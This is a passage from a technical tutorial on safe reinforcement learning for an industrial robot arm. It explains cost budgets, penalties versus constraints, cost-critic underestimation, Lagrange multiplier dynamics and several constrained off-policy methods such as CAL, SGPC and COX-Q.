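At γ = 0.99, κ is about 2,300, so an intended limit of 0.17% becomes about 400%, which guarantees nothing. At γ = 0.999, κ is only about 1.7. The cost can have a different discount factor from the reward, but a higher one requires the critic to predict further ahead.

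Even with the right conversion, 0.00017 is a very small number for a neural network to estimate. It is the average discounted cost for an arm that makes one contact per shift. An arm that makes one contact in every episode, or 576 per shift, has an average of 0.1, so a critic with an error of 0.1 cannot distinguish the two arms.

If the critic's estimate is 0.1 too low, the reckless arm appears to cause no harm, and the Lagrange multiplier falls. If the estimate is 0.1 too high, the good arm appears to be nearly 600 times over budget, and the multiplier keeps rising until the arm barely moves. Averaging over many states would partly cancel random errors, but not a consistent bias. The critic can still be useful for comparing actions, because the predicted cost just before a contact is close to 1, so an error of 0.1 matters little there.

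One solution is to train on a more frequent event. Suppose the logs show one hard contact for every 1,000 steps within 2 cm of the frame. The budget then becomes about 1.7 such steps per episode, or 0.17 after discounting. An error of 0.1 is still more than half the budget, but a designer could allow for it with a safety margin. However, the ratio comes from past policies, and a new policy might have fewer near misses but hit harder when it makes contact, so the engineer still has to count hard contacts separately.

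A budget of zero would make the conversion unnecessary, because all four forms are then equivalent if any cost counts as a violation. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue for a zero budget whenever a violation is catastrophic. In their view, positive budgets suit quantities such as wear or battery use, where some cost is acceptable. Training is harder with a zero budget because the measured cost is never under budget, so an ordinary multiplier can rise but never fall. Wagner and colleagues write that multiplier methods often produce policies that are either unsafe or too cautious to finish the task. Their alternative, an on-policy method, requires each update to achieve only a set fraction of the largest cost reduction available, which leaves room to improve the reward.

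### Penalty or constraint

A designer could skip all this and subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each unsafe step. Ray and colleagues objected that nobody knows the right penalty in advance. Sometimes no right penalty exists. Suppose the arm can choose among three swings:

| Swing | Parts per episode | Unsafe steps per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 10 | 0 |
| Medium | 13 | 6 |
| Fast | 20 | 10 |

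With a limit of six unsafe steps, the medium swing is the best of the three. With a penalty of p points per unsafe step instead, the slow, medium and fast swings score 10, 13 − 6p and 20 − 10p respectively. The fast swing scores highest if p is below 1 and the slow one if p is above 1, so no penalty makes the medium swing the best.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove that the same thing can happen in a simple one-variable problem. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give an example where no weighted sum of rewards produces the best policy, so ordinary primal-dual training, which adjusts the multiplier during training, fails too. On the arm, λ would fluctuate around 1 while the policy alternated between slow and fast.

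Using the fast swing in 60% of episodes and the slow one in the rest would average six unsafe steps and 16 delivered parts per episode, which is better than the medium swing if the limit applies to the average. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues deliberately produce this kind of switching by including the current multipliers in the policy's state. This switching would still be unacceptable at a site where no episode may exceed six unsafe steps.

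In one example from Ramirez and colleagues, finding a penalty that removed half of a network's weights took seven full training runs, while a constrained method needed one. They also worry about accountability, because lowering a penalty looks like routine tuning, whereas a safety officer can see and refuse a proposal to raise a limit from one contact per shift to two.

But a well-chosen penalty can work. In *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025), a simulated four-legged robot trained with a fixed penalty kept its tilt below 10 degrees and stayed within its limits throughout learning. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a simulated humanoid learned to squat, and PPO with a penalty matched the constrained method on both safety and reward once the researchers had found a suitable weight. That weight depended heavily on the task. On a simulated drone, raising the penalties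 made PPO's training unstable.

Fixed penalties seem to cause more trouble for off-policy methods. In *Handling Cost and Constraints with Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Markowitz, Silverberg and Collins tested SAC and TD3, a similar off-policy method, on simulated robots navigating among obstacles. Each cost event subtracted a fixed amount from the reward. Both methods generally performed poorly, and larger penalties made them worse.

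Markowitz and colleagues trace this to the critic, which has to predict rewards and penalties as a single sum. Its errors affect the two unequally, and early in training the policy tends to improve mainly on whichever is easier. For example, an arm that avoids every penalty by standing still may never learn to deliver parts. Across 24 combinations of robot, obstacles, task and penalty, SAC and TD3 usually collected rewards well only when they almost ignored the penalties. Resetting the networks periodically helped, but on a real robot each reset could lead to another period of unsafe behaviour.

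The researchers then trained separate critics for reward and cost, with a weight that adjusted to meet a cost target. Every method met its target, including SAC and TD3. The targets were fairly loose, at half the cost of an agent trained to ignore cost, so this doesn't show that SAC could limit an arm to one contact per shift. Separating the cost also didn't remove the difference in reward. The researchers' own method, OPAC², which does not directly maximise the critic's output, earned the most reward in every environment they tested.

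Combining penalties and constraints can also backfire. Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, trained a simulated four-legged robot with an arm for work on the Moon. Their method gives each violation a chance of ending the episode and scales down the reward to match. If that chance is 80%, a violation also shrinks a 5-point penalty for jerky motion to 1 point. They solved this by rewriting each penalty as a positive reward for smooth motion, stability or low power use.

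For the conveyor arm, contact with the frame should be a constraint because the site has set a limit on it. Smooth motion and low energy use are preferences, so a small penalty is enough for them.

### Limits to enforce outside the policy

Some limits don't need to be learned. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) separates explicit constraints, which software can check with a formula, from implicit ones, which need a learned function because the system is too complex for a formula. A joint's range is an explicit constraint. The controller can read the joint's angle and block any command that would move it past its stop, whereas a policy trained to stay within the range would do so only most of the time.

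Ishihara and colleagues squash their policy's output into a fixed range and rescale it into target positions, which a conventional controller follows. The conveyor arm's policy outputs speeds instead. Capping those speeds does not stop a joint from reaching the end of its range, so the arm's controller also has to slow each joint as it approaches that limit.

The motor drives should enforce torque limits. The policy acts 20 times a second, so at 1 m/s the arm moves 5 cm between decisions, which is more than the 2 cm margin around the frame. A drive measures motor current far more often and can limit the force of a contact before the policy receives its next reading.

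The emergency stop should cut motor power through a circuit that still works if the computer running the policy crashes. During training, the software should record each emergency stop as a cost. If it records only the end of an episode, the policy may learn to treat the behaviour that led to the stop as harmless.

The learned constraint is most useful for harm that depends on several steps of motion, such as when the arm swings fast while holding a part that is starting to slip. The frame is a borderline case. It never moves, so software can check each command against its position, but that check must also allow for the arm's stopping distance.

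## Training the cost estimate and the penalty weight

The arm relies on a learned cost critic and a learned multiplier λ to avoid harm that no simple formula can check. The critic predicts the cost, and λ turns that prediction into a penalty. In plain SAC-Lag, the prediction tends to be too low and λ reacts late. Either fault can make the policy exceed its cost limit.

### Why the predicted cost is too low

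Suppose five slightly different swings each have a true discounted cost of 12, and the critic's prediction for each has a random error with mean zero and standard deviation 2. Whenever λ is above zero, the actor update pushes the policy towards low predicted cost, and so towards the swing that the critic has underestimated most. If the errors are normally distributed, the policy ends up with a swing whose predicted cost is about 9.7 on average, although its true cost is 12.

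In symbols, if the prediction Q̂_c equals the true cost plus an error that averages zero, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_a \hat Q_c(s,a)\big] \;\le\; \min_a Q_c(s,a) .$$

SAC corrects for the same effect in its reward critics, but SAC-Lag has only one cost critic and no such correction for cost.

Temporal-difference learning then spreads the error to earlier steps, because each low prediction becomes part of the target for the step before it. If this selection makes every target 0.02 too low, the accumulated error at γ = 0.99 can reach 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2.

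Overestimates of cost spread less because the policy tends to avoid the actions they affect, as Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) note in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*. The robot may therefore never discover that such an action was safe.

Wu and colleagues measured the error in SAC-Lag by running the current policy for 100 episodes and comparing its average discounted cost with the critic's prediction. On both example tasks, the prediction was far too low and the policy exceeded its cost limit. Gao, Ding and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes per comparison and found the same bias in two on-policy methods, so training on fresh data doesn't remove it. Old data can make the bias worse because the buffer is full of actions that earlier policies chose. The critic therefore has less evidence about the actions the current policy prefers,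 and the actor can exploit the larger errors that result.

Adding a fixed margin to every cost doesn't solve the problem. When Gao and colleagues tried margins of 3, 5 and 15, performance fell, and a margin of 5 led to more violations than a margin of 3. Their own method, MICE, stores recent states in which the robot incurred a cost and adds an extra cost only to new states that resemble them. It also compares the critic's estimates with measured costs and reduces the extra cost if the estimates are now too high. In simulated navigation and running tasks, MICE greatly reduced violations without losing reward. MICE is on-policy, though Li and colleagues think the idea could also work off-policy.

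### Why a small error matters

A cost critic that is always 1 too low still ranks actions correctly, but it biases updates to the multiplier λ. With a limit of 12, a policy with a true cost of 12.5 would have an estimated cost of 11.5, so λ would fall when it should rise. The policy would settle at an estimated cost of 12 and a true cost of 13. For the conveyor arm, whose budget of six unsafe steps per episode is about 0.5 after discounting, the same error would triple the permitted cost.

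*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a problem that remains even with a perfect critic. For a fixed policy with average cost J and cost limit d, the multiplier λ is chosen to minimise λ(d − J). The best λ is zero if J is below d and the largest allowed value if J is above it, so a tiny change in cost can switch the best penalty weight from zero to the maximum.

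Most algorithms avoid this jump by moving λ in small steps. In *SafeRL-Kit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a software library for autonomous driving, the multiplier's learning rate is 30 times smaller than the policy's, because the method requires the policy to adapt faster than the penalty. The drawback, as Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, is that training may produce many unsafe versions of the policy before the penalty takes full effect.

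*Structural Dual Adaptation* instead adds a quadratic term to the multiplier's objective. In its simplest form, with strength η, the best multiplier becomes

$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\; (J-d)/\eta\big),$$

which rises smoothly from zero. But this λ is positive only while the policy is over its limit. If the task rewards unsafe behaviour, the policy has to stay slightly over the limit to keep any penalty at all.

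### CAL: a cautious estimate and a quicker penalty

Wu and colleagues' method, conservative augmented Lagrangian (CAL), changes both the estimate and the penalty. It trains several cost critics on the same data, with different initial weights, and replaces the single prediction with an upper confidence bound:

$$\hat Q_c^{\text{UCB}} = \text{mean of the critics} + k \times \text{their standard deviation}.$$

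The critics' estimates tend to differ for actions with little data in the buffer, so the bound steers the policy away from unfamiliar actions as well as high-cost ones. Each critic still trains on its own ordinary target. The margin affects only the actor and multiplier updates, so it doesn't build up from one target to the next.

CAL also adds a quadratic penalty to the policy's objective, a technique known as the augmented Lagrangian. In the actor update, this replaces λ with an effective weight

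$$\tilde\lambda = \max\Big(0,\; \lambda + \beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat Q_c^{\text{UCB}}] - d\big)\Big),$$

where β sets the strength of the extra term. (Wu and colleagues call it c, which here stands for cost.)

Suppose the discounted limit is 12 and four critics predict 8, 10, 12 and 14 for every state in a batch. Their mean is 11, so a method that uses only the mean would treat the policy as safe and lower the penalty. Their standard deviation is 2.24, so with k = 0.5 the bound is 12.12, just over the limit. If λ is 0.4 and β is 10, the effective weight immediately rises to about 1.6, four times λ, before λ itself increases.

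With more data, the critics predict 10, 11, 11 and 12. The mean is still 11, but the standard deviation has fallen to 0.71 and the bound to 11.35. The formula now gives a negative number, so the effective weight is zero and the policy is trained to maximize reward without a cost penalty.

Removing the penalty quickly is right only if the true cost is about 11. The critics learn from the same records, so they can share an error. If the true cost were 13, four critics that all estimated 11 would remove the penalty just as quickly.

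Wu and colleagues compared CAL with three off-policy methods on navigation tasks and on running tasks in which the cost was the robot's speed. When data was limited, CAL did better than all three on every task. It also earned rewards comparable to those of the best on-policy methods, which trained for 5 million steps, but it used far fewer steps and caused far fewer violations during training. None of the on-policy methods met the cost limit on every task.

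Some of CAL's speed may come from heavy reuse of data. It made 20 updates per simulated step on most tasks, generally more than the other off-policy methods. When the researchers increased the other methods' updates on two tasks, those methods earned higher rewards but were no better at meeting the cost limit.

Removing either part of CAL made it perform worse. With k = 0, violations rose sharply, and on two navigation tasks the policy never got within its limit. With β = 0, performance swung widely, which worsened both reward and safety. Setting either value too high slowed progress on reward. Extra critics helped mainly on a harder task. The best k hardly varied between tasks, but the best β ranged from 10 to 1,000, which makes tuning difficult on a real robot if each new value requires another training run. On one navigation task where costs were rare, even the raised estimate was no higher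 than the true cost early in training.

Wu and colleagues also tested CAL on an advertising platform, where software bid on behalf of 47,244 advertisers for four weeks. The software had to maximise the advertisers' total payments while giving each one a target return. The policy stayed fixed for a week at a time, as a factory might freeze a controller between maintenance days. In the third and fourth weeks, CAL brought in more than twice the payments of any of the four other methods. It also had the lowest violation rates, at 18.2% and 17.3%, compared with 19.5% to 23.1% for the others. These rates are still far too high for a limit that protects people.

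### Allowing for bad luck

CAL's margin covers errors caused by too little data, but not random variation in cost between episodes. If a greasy part occasionally slips and drags the arm off course, the critics can all give the same estimate of the average cost even though individual episodes vary widely.

Worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC), a method from 2021, also predicts the variance of the cost. It then uses CVaR, the average over the worst fraction q of outcomes, in place of the mean. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) gives the formula for costs that follow a bell curve:

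$$\mathrm{CVaR}_q(s,a) = \mu_C(s,a) + \frac{\phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(1-q)\big)}{q}\sqrt{v_C(s,a)} .$$

Here μ_C and v_C are the predicted mean and variance, and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve. For the worst 10% of outcomes, the fraction multiplying the standard deviation is about 1.75. A swing with a mean cost of 11 and a standard deviation of 2 counts as 14.5, which is over a limit of 12. If the parts really do slip, more data won't shrink this margin of 3.5.

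A critic can learn the variance through the average squared cost. If C′ is the cost after the current step, the squared total is

$$(c+\gamma C')^2 = c^2 + 2\gamma c\,C' + \gamma^2 C'^2 ,$$

so the target needs predictions of both C′ and its square. Subtracting the squared mean from the result gives the variance. Any error in the predicted mean therefore affects the variance too. Wu and colleagues found a variance learned in this step-by-step way less stable than the disagreement between critics, and suggest this as one reason why CAL beat WCSAC.

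The multiplier λ can also become too small or too large. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) notes that WCSAC updates λ from the critic's estimate of risk, so if the critic underestimates bad outcomes early on, the penalty stays too small. Kim and Oh describe the opposite problem, in which many early violations raise λ so much that the policy becomes far too cautious. In their simulation of a wheeled robot, WCSAC's policy kept the robot at its starting position.

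*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* avoided this feedback by fixing the penalty weight λ at 5, and judged the result by measured costs instead of the critic's predictions. The limit was an average cost of 25 over the worst 10% of episodes. WCSAC met it in all three training runs on two of four locomotion tasks. The paper's method, OQ-SAC, met it in every run on three tasks and in four of five runs on the fourth.

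Critics can also describe the range of outcomes without assuming a bell curve. A *quantile critic* predicts several points in the distribution, such as the 10th, 30th, 50th, 70th and 90th percentiles. *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics* (2020) introduced a way to use these critics to reduce overestimation of reward. The method pools the values from several critics, sorts them and drops the highest before calculating the target. Li and colleagues' method, COX-Q, drops the lowest values when estimating cost.

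Suppose one cost critic predicts 2, 6, 9, 14 and 26, and another predicts 4, 8, 11, 12 and 18. The ten values average 11. Dropping the 2 and the 4 raises the average to 13. Training then computes the next targets from the remaining values, so this increase can accumulate from step to step, unlike CAL's margin.

That makes the number of dropped values an important setting. *Automating Control of Overestimation Bias for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that the best number for reward estimates varies by task. On navigation tasks with rare costs, Li and colleagues dropped none, because dropping too many can hinder learning, and based the penalty on the upper part of the pooled distribution instead. Their critic's average error shrank towards zero during training, while the other off-policy methods, including CAL and WCSAC, were either too cautious or unstable.

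Early in training, Li and colleagues' critic still underestimated cost, and the policy exceeded its cost limit. They conclude that when costs are rare, underestimation is a bigger obstacle than the choice of exploration method.

### Correcting for old data

Kim and Oh's off-policy TRC (trust region CVaR) corrects for the fact that older policies collected much of the data. Let μ be the policy that collected a record, π the current policy and π′ a proposed update. The method estimates the cost of π′ as

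$$J_C(\pi) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mu}\left[\frac{\pi'(a|s)}{\mu(a|s)}\,A_C(s,a)\right].$$

J_C(π) comes from fresh runs of the current policy. A_C is the extra cost of taking action a instead of following the current policy in that state. The ratio reweights each old record. For example, if the old policy was four times as likely as the new one to choose a certain fast swing, a record of that swing gets a weight of one quarter. A similar formula estimates the squared cost, and the two estimates together give the CVaR. To calculate the ratio, the software must store the probability of each action when the robot takes it. A log of a human operator's commands wouldn't contain these probabilities.

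The ratio corrects for how often each policy chooses an action, but the states still come from the old policy. Off-policy TRC therefore limits each update to a *trust region* around the current policy, which shrinks as that policy gets further from the one that collected the data. Within this region, the method maximizes reward while keeping the estimated CVaR under the limit. If no policy in the region meets the limit, the update reduces CVaR without regard to reward. The method doesn't use a Lagrange multiplier, so it has no slow-moving penalty to tune.

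When Kim and Oh treated old data as if the current policy had collected it, violations rose. On a navigation task, increasing the amount of data in each update from 2,000 to 10,000 steps cut total training violations from about 85,000 to 28,000 but also reduced the reward by 15%.

They also tested the method on a Jackal, a wheeled robot that had to reach a series of goals among boxes and walls. They trained the policy in simulation with eight randomly placed obstacles, then ran it on the real robot without further training. Coming within 20 cm of an obstacle counted as a failure. Over ten real episodes, neither the off-policy nor the on-policy version of TRC had any failures or constraint violations. CPO, which limits only average cost, had a failure.

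The test shows that the finished policy can work on a real robot, but it did not involve off-policy learning on the robot. Ten episodes without a failure are also weak evidence of reliability, because a policy that fails in a quarter of episodes would still have about a 6% chance of completing all ten.

### A multiplier that reacts sooner

The ordinary multiplier update adds up past violations. Control engineers call this *integral* control, and it tends to overshoot. λ keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost falls back to the limit. The heavy penalty then pushes the cost well below the limit, and λ falls until the cost rises above the limit again.

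Stooke and colleagues add two terms that are standard in industrial controllers. The *proportional* term responds to the current violation and the *derivative* term to a rise in cost since the last update:

$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\; K_P\,(J-d) + K_I\,I + K_D\max(0,\,J-J_{\text{previous}})\big).$$

I is the running total of J − d and can't fall below zero. The three K values are settings. This is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control. The table shows how λ responds to the same series of costs with and without the new terms, for K_P = 0.2, K_I = 0.1 and K_D = 0.1.

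| Measured cost (limit 12) | λ, integral only | λ, PID |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 15 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 13 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 11 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The PID penalty is highest when the cost is highest. The integral-only penalty peaks one step later and is still strong when the cost is below the limit. The integral term is still necessary because it can hold λ above zero once the cost has settled exactly at the limit.

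Stooke and colleagues tested the idea with PPO on simulated robots. With the ordinary update, the cost oscillated or overshot in most of the environments. The proportional term damped most of these oscillations while keeping rewards fairly high over a wide range of settings. Raising K_I alone also reduced the oscillations, but λ then swung between extremes and the reward fell. CAL's quadratic penalty has a similar effect to the proportional term.

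All these settings depend on the scale of the reward. If every reward is multiplied by ten, λ must also be ten times larger to have the same effect. Stooke and colleagues remove this dependence by rescaling the cost part of each policy update to match the size of the reward part.

Their controller also used measured episode costs, whereas in SAC-Lag's standard equations λ depends on the critic's prediction. PID control can't correct a biased input. If the critic's prediction is always 1 too low, a well-tuned controller will bring the policy smoothly to a true cost of 13. An off-policy learner could use measured costs to set λ and use the critic only to compare actions, though measured costs are noisy and include the effects of exploration.

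The evidence for PID control is mixed. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID and the ordinary update, even after extensive tuning. On a simulated car task, PID lowered the average cost from 16.7 to 13.7, but the cost that only 1% of episodes exceeded rose from 64 to 83. In Liu and colleagues' tests with a cost limit of 25, adding PID to SAC cut the average cost on one running task from 195 to 3, but the average was over the limit on three other tasks.

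*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. It includes PID and the ordinary update as special cases, and reports results only from simulation. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each state its own multiplier, so the arm could face a heavy penalty near the frame and none over the bench. The method also uses a quadratic penalty like CAL's, and it beat SAC-Lag on a set of eight simulated tasks.

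### Pulling the policy towards a safer action

SGPC (safety-guiding policy constraint), which Liu and colleagues published in November 2026, addresses another cause of oscillation. Once the policy is within its limit, λ falls, the reward dominates training, and the policy may exceed the limit again. SGPC keeps a second penalty weight that does not fall when λ does.

For each state in a training batch, the software takes the policy's action a and tries 15 or 63 small random changes to it, along with no change at all. It then picks the change Δa that minimises

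$$0.1\,\lVert\Delta a\rVert_1 + \max\big(0,\; \hat Q_c(s,a+\Delta a) - d\big),$$

where ‖Δa‖₁ is the total size of the change across all joints. With a limit of 12, suppose the arm's current swing has a predicted cost of 14. Leaving it alone scores 2. A change of size 0.3 that lowers the prediction to 12.5 scores 0.53, and a change of size 0.9 that lowers it to 11 scores 0.09. The software picks the last of these and adds a penalty to the actor update that pulls the policy towards the altered swing.

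A second multiplier, μ, sets the strength of this pull. It grows whenever the search finds a better action and otherwise stays the same, so if the policy drifts out of the safe region, the pull returns at full strength. All this happens only in training, and the robot still carries out the policy's action even when the search has found a safer one.

The method also includes a correction for a biased critic. It subtracts the average cost measured in recent episodes from the critic's average prediction, and shifts the predictions used in the search by the difference. Liu and colleagues call this a heuristic because the two averages cover different states and time spans. A single shift also can't correct a critic whose predictions are too low near the frame and too high elsewhere.

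The table gives average results over 500 test episodes with a limit of 25.

| Task | SAC-Lag cost | SAC-PID cost | SAC-SGPC cost | SAC-Lag reward | SAC-SGPC reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 22.1 | 27.9 | 7.0 | 1,331 | 2,886 |
| Half-cheetah | 195.3 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 3,322 | 2,658 |
| Hopper | 17.1 | 34.1 | 4.0 | 932 | 1,121 |
| Walker | 27.1 | 17.1 | 1.5 | 921 | 2,831 |
| Humanoid | 0.5 | 8.9 | 0.0 | 5,974 | 6,006 |
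| Point robot, goals | 21.3 | 26.5 | 12.6 | 20.6 | 25.6 |
| Car, goals | 25.9 | 23.1 | 13.0 | 34.8 | 31.8 |
| Point robot, buttons | 26.9 | 22.0 | 14.4 | 32.6 | 29.4 |

SAC-SGPC's average cost was under the limit on all eight tasks, and it earned more reward than SAC-Lag on five. SAC-Lag's average cost of 195 on the half-cheetah has a standard deviation of 389, which is what one training run with a very high cost and four with almost none would produce. Someone who trained SAC-Lag only once on that task might have seen no problem.

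Liu and colleagues also tried limits of 15 and 5 on four tasks, and SAC-SGPC again stayed under them on average. But on the point robot's goal task, the average cost of 12.6 has a standard deviation of 16.7, so some individual episodes must have gone over 25.

The number of random changes had an erratic effect on cost. On the hopper, the average cost was 4.0 with 16 candidates (including no change), 41.9 with 64, 18.9 with 256 and 1.0 with 1,024. The default for running tasks is 16, but nothing in the method explains why 64 was so much worse, and a team with a new robot would have to find a good number itself. The reported costs come from testing, not training. Liu and colleagues leave real robots to future work.

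### Checking the critic

All of these methods rely on learned cost predictions, and all except off-policy TRC penalise the policy through the cost critic. The most direct way to check the predictions is to freeze the policy, run it, and compare predicted with measured cost. For each recorded step, the software adds up the discounted costs that followed and subtracts the total from the critic's prediction. If the average difference is negative, the critic underestimates cost.

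For the conveyor arm, 100 one-minute episodes take 1 hour and 40 minutes. The policy should act with the same randomness as in training, because the critic predicts the costs of that behaviour. The comparison should also leave out roughly the last 15 seconds of each episode, because the recording ends before all the costs relevant to those predictions have occurred.

The engineer should group the results by distance from the frame, because errors can cancel out in an average. A critic that is 0.2 too high over the bench and 0.2 too low beside the frame may look accurate overall.

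The training logs give warnings too:

| What the logs show | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| λ stays near zero while measured cost is over the limit | The critic underestimates cost | Compare predicted with measured cost |
| Cost and λ rise and fall in cycles, with λ peaking about a quarter of a cycle later | The multiplier reacts too slowly | Add a proportional term or a quadratic penalty |
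| λ keeps climbing and the arm hardly moves | The critic overestimates cost, or no useful policy can meet the limit | Compare the costs, then see whether a slow, hand-written controller can meet the limit |
| Every prediction is near zero and the critics agree | The buffer contains too few costs | Count the separate unsafe events |

When costs are rare, a failed cost critic is easy to mistake for a successful one. If one step in 10,000 has a cost, only about one in 39 batches of 256 records will contain any cost. A critic that always predicts zero would then have a very small training error, and an ensemble of such critics would agree almost perfectly. Drawing the same near-collision from the buffer 700 times doesn't help much, because it is still one event from one direction.

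Li and colleagues suggest prioritised replay, which draws the records with the largest prediction errors more often. This makes better use of the unsafe events in the buffer but adds no new ones. The engineer can add more by slowly driving the arm into a foam copy of the frame from many directions.

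## Keeping exploration within the safety budget

Pushing the arm into a foam frame gives the cost critic more to learn from, but even a perfect cost critic would not make training safe. The critic predicts the cost of taking one action and then following the trained policy, and the Lagrange multiplier limits only that predicted cost. An off-policy learner can collect its data with a different, riskier policy.

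The difference adds up because a bolder policy departs from the trained one at every step. Suppose each of its actions raises the predicted cost by 0.05. Each increase looks small, but with γ = 0.99 the discounted total rises by 0.05/(1 − 0.99) = 5, ten times the conveyor arm's budget of about 0.5.

### Optimistic exploration

SAC explores by sampling actions on either side of its mean action, with no preference for the more promising side. *Optimistic exploration* shifts the mean towards actions that might be better than predicted. As in CAL, disagreement between critics indicates missing data. The learner adds a few standard deviations of the critics' reward predictions to their average, so an unfamiliar action can outscore a familiar one with a better average.

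Li and colleagues give the formula from optimistic actor-critic, a 2019 method that has no safety cost:

$$\mu_E = \mu_T + \sqrt{2\delta}\;\frac{\Sigma\, g}{\sqrt{g^{\top}\Sigma\, g}} .$$

Here μ_T is the trained policy's mean action, Σ describes the spread of its sampled actions, and g is the direction in which the optimistic score rises fastest. The setting δ limits how far the exploring policy can depart from the trained one. For a single joint with δ = 0.5, the mean action shifts by one standard deviation.

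In the earlier example, the arm's mean swing cleared the frame by 3 cm, and exploration varied the clearance with a standard deviation of about 1 cm, so roughly one swing in six came within 2 cm and incurred a cost. If the most promising swings lie closer to the frame, shifting exploration toward them by one standard deviation cuts the mean clearance to 2 cm, and half of the swings incur a cost. The test cost stays the same because evaluation uses the unshifted mean.

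ORAC, the method from McCarthy and colleagues, is optimistic about cost as well as reward. It lowers each point of the predicted cost distribution according to how much the critics disagree, then averages the worst part of what remains. It is therefore optimistic about missing data but still cautious about bad luck. The weight on cost during exploration is

$$\bar\lambda = \max\big(0,\; \lambda - (d - \hat Q_c^{\text{low}})\big).$$

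Suppose the limit is 12, λ is 2, and the critics' cost estimates average 12.5 with a standard deviation of 2. Subtracting one standard deviation gives 10.5, and the weight falls from 2 to 0.5. ORAC then explores as if the action were well within budget, even though the average estimate exceeds it. CAL's conservative estimate adds half a standard deviation, giving 13.5.

ORAC also starts with a large shift. In the published formula, the mean for a single joint begins four standard deviations from the trained policy's mean, and the gap shrinks steadily to zero during training.

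McCarthy and colleagues justify this boldness with a maze that has two routes to the goal. The short route usually has a cost of 2, but the cost rises to 20 if a hidden guard is present. The long route always has a cost of 4. The average cost over the worst 5% of episodes must not exceed 5, so only the long route is acceptable. When the guard appears in 15% of episodes, the short route's average cost over all episodes is 4.7. SAC-Lag limits only this overall average, and it always took the short route.

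WCSAC, the cautious method that ORAC extends, found the long route in six of ten training runs, and ORAC found it in all ten. With a 10% chance of a guard, WCSAC found it in three runs and ORAC in eight. McCarthy and colleagues think WCSAC overestimated the long route's cost and so never explored it properly. They had also placed a small bonus in one corner to encourage exploration of that route, so ORAC's results were not due to optimism alone.

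The gains were smaller on harder tasks. In a simulated goal-reaching task with a cost limit of 10, ORAC earned a reward of 34.2 and WCSAC 33.8, at average costs of 4.9 and 5.0. In a simulated building with random power cuts, where the reward is negative and measures demand on the grid, ORAC scored −1,299 and WCSAC −1,418. Their costs in the worst 5% of episodes were 703 and 700, both under the limit of 720.

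These are all test results. McCarthy and colleagues say plainly that ORAC aims for a safe finished policy and does not guarantee safe exploration.

### How COX-Q limits the shift

COX-Q keeps the optimistic shift but adds three controls: on its direction, on its length, and on the largest shift allowed.

When predicted cost is below the limit, COX-Q's exploration direction follows the reward alone according to Li and colleagues' text, although their pseudocode also subtracts a weighted cost term. When predicted cost is above the limit, COX-Q starts with g_r − λg_c, where g_r and g_c are the directions in which optimistic reward and cost rise fastest. It then changes this direction as little as possible to keep predicted reward from falling and predicted cost from rising.

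Suppose the arm is over its limit and adjusting two joints with equal spread. Moving the first joint brings the elbow closer to the frame, while moving the second slides it along the frame. Let g_r = (3, 1) and g_c = (1, 0). With λ = 1, the combined direction is (2, 1), which moves the elbow closer. COX-Q removes the part that raises cost, leaving (0, 1), which slides the elbow along the frame and still raises the predicted reward.

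With λ = 5, the combined direction is (−2, 1), which moves the elbow away but lowers the reward. COX-Q now removes the part that lowers the reward, leaving (−0.5, 1.5). The elbow still moves away, but the predicted cost falls only about a third as much for a shift of the same size. If the elbow is next to a steel frame, an engineer might well drop the condition that protects the reward.

To set the length, COX-Q compares two numbers. The remaining budget r is the limit d minus the critics' average predicted cost for the current mean action. The slope s is how fast that prediction rises along the chosen direction. If the prediction falls along that direction, COX-Q takes the longest step allowed, η. If it rises and the predicted cost is already over the limit, COX-Q takes no step at all. If it rises and some budget remains, the step is

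$$\eta^* = \min\big(\eta,\; r/s\big).$$

Suppose the remaining budget is 1, the cost rises by 2 per unit of step, and the full step is 0.8. The full step would add 1.6 to the predicted cost and overshoot the limit by 0.6. COX-Q shortens the step to 1/2 = 0.5, which uses up the budget exactly.

The calculation applies only to the mean action. The robot still adds SAC's random variation, so if the mean is at the limit, about half of the sampled actions have a predicted cost above it. The rule also depends on an accurate average prediction. If the critics' average is 1 too low, the arm in the example actually had no budget left, and the step of 0.5 puts it 1 over the limit. Li and colleagues warn that the cost incurred during data collection is not effectively controlled while the critics are unreliable, especially early in training.

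Even with perfect critics, the rule checks each shifted action as if the arm would return to the trained policy immediately afterwards. But the arm will shift its next action too, so the extra costs accumulate as in the calculation at the start of this section.

The last control can catch this because it uses measured costs. COX-Q averages the cost over recent steps in the replay buffer, reduces δ when that average is over budget, and lets δ grow back towards its maximum when it is under. Li and colleagues introduced it for another reason: near the best policy, the chosen direction keeps reversing and the shift becomes extra noise. The published formula minimises δ(d − recent cost), which would widen the shift when costs are high. Maximising the same expression gives the behaviour the paper describes, so the sign is worth checking before implementation.

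### Results where costs are frequent

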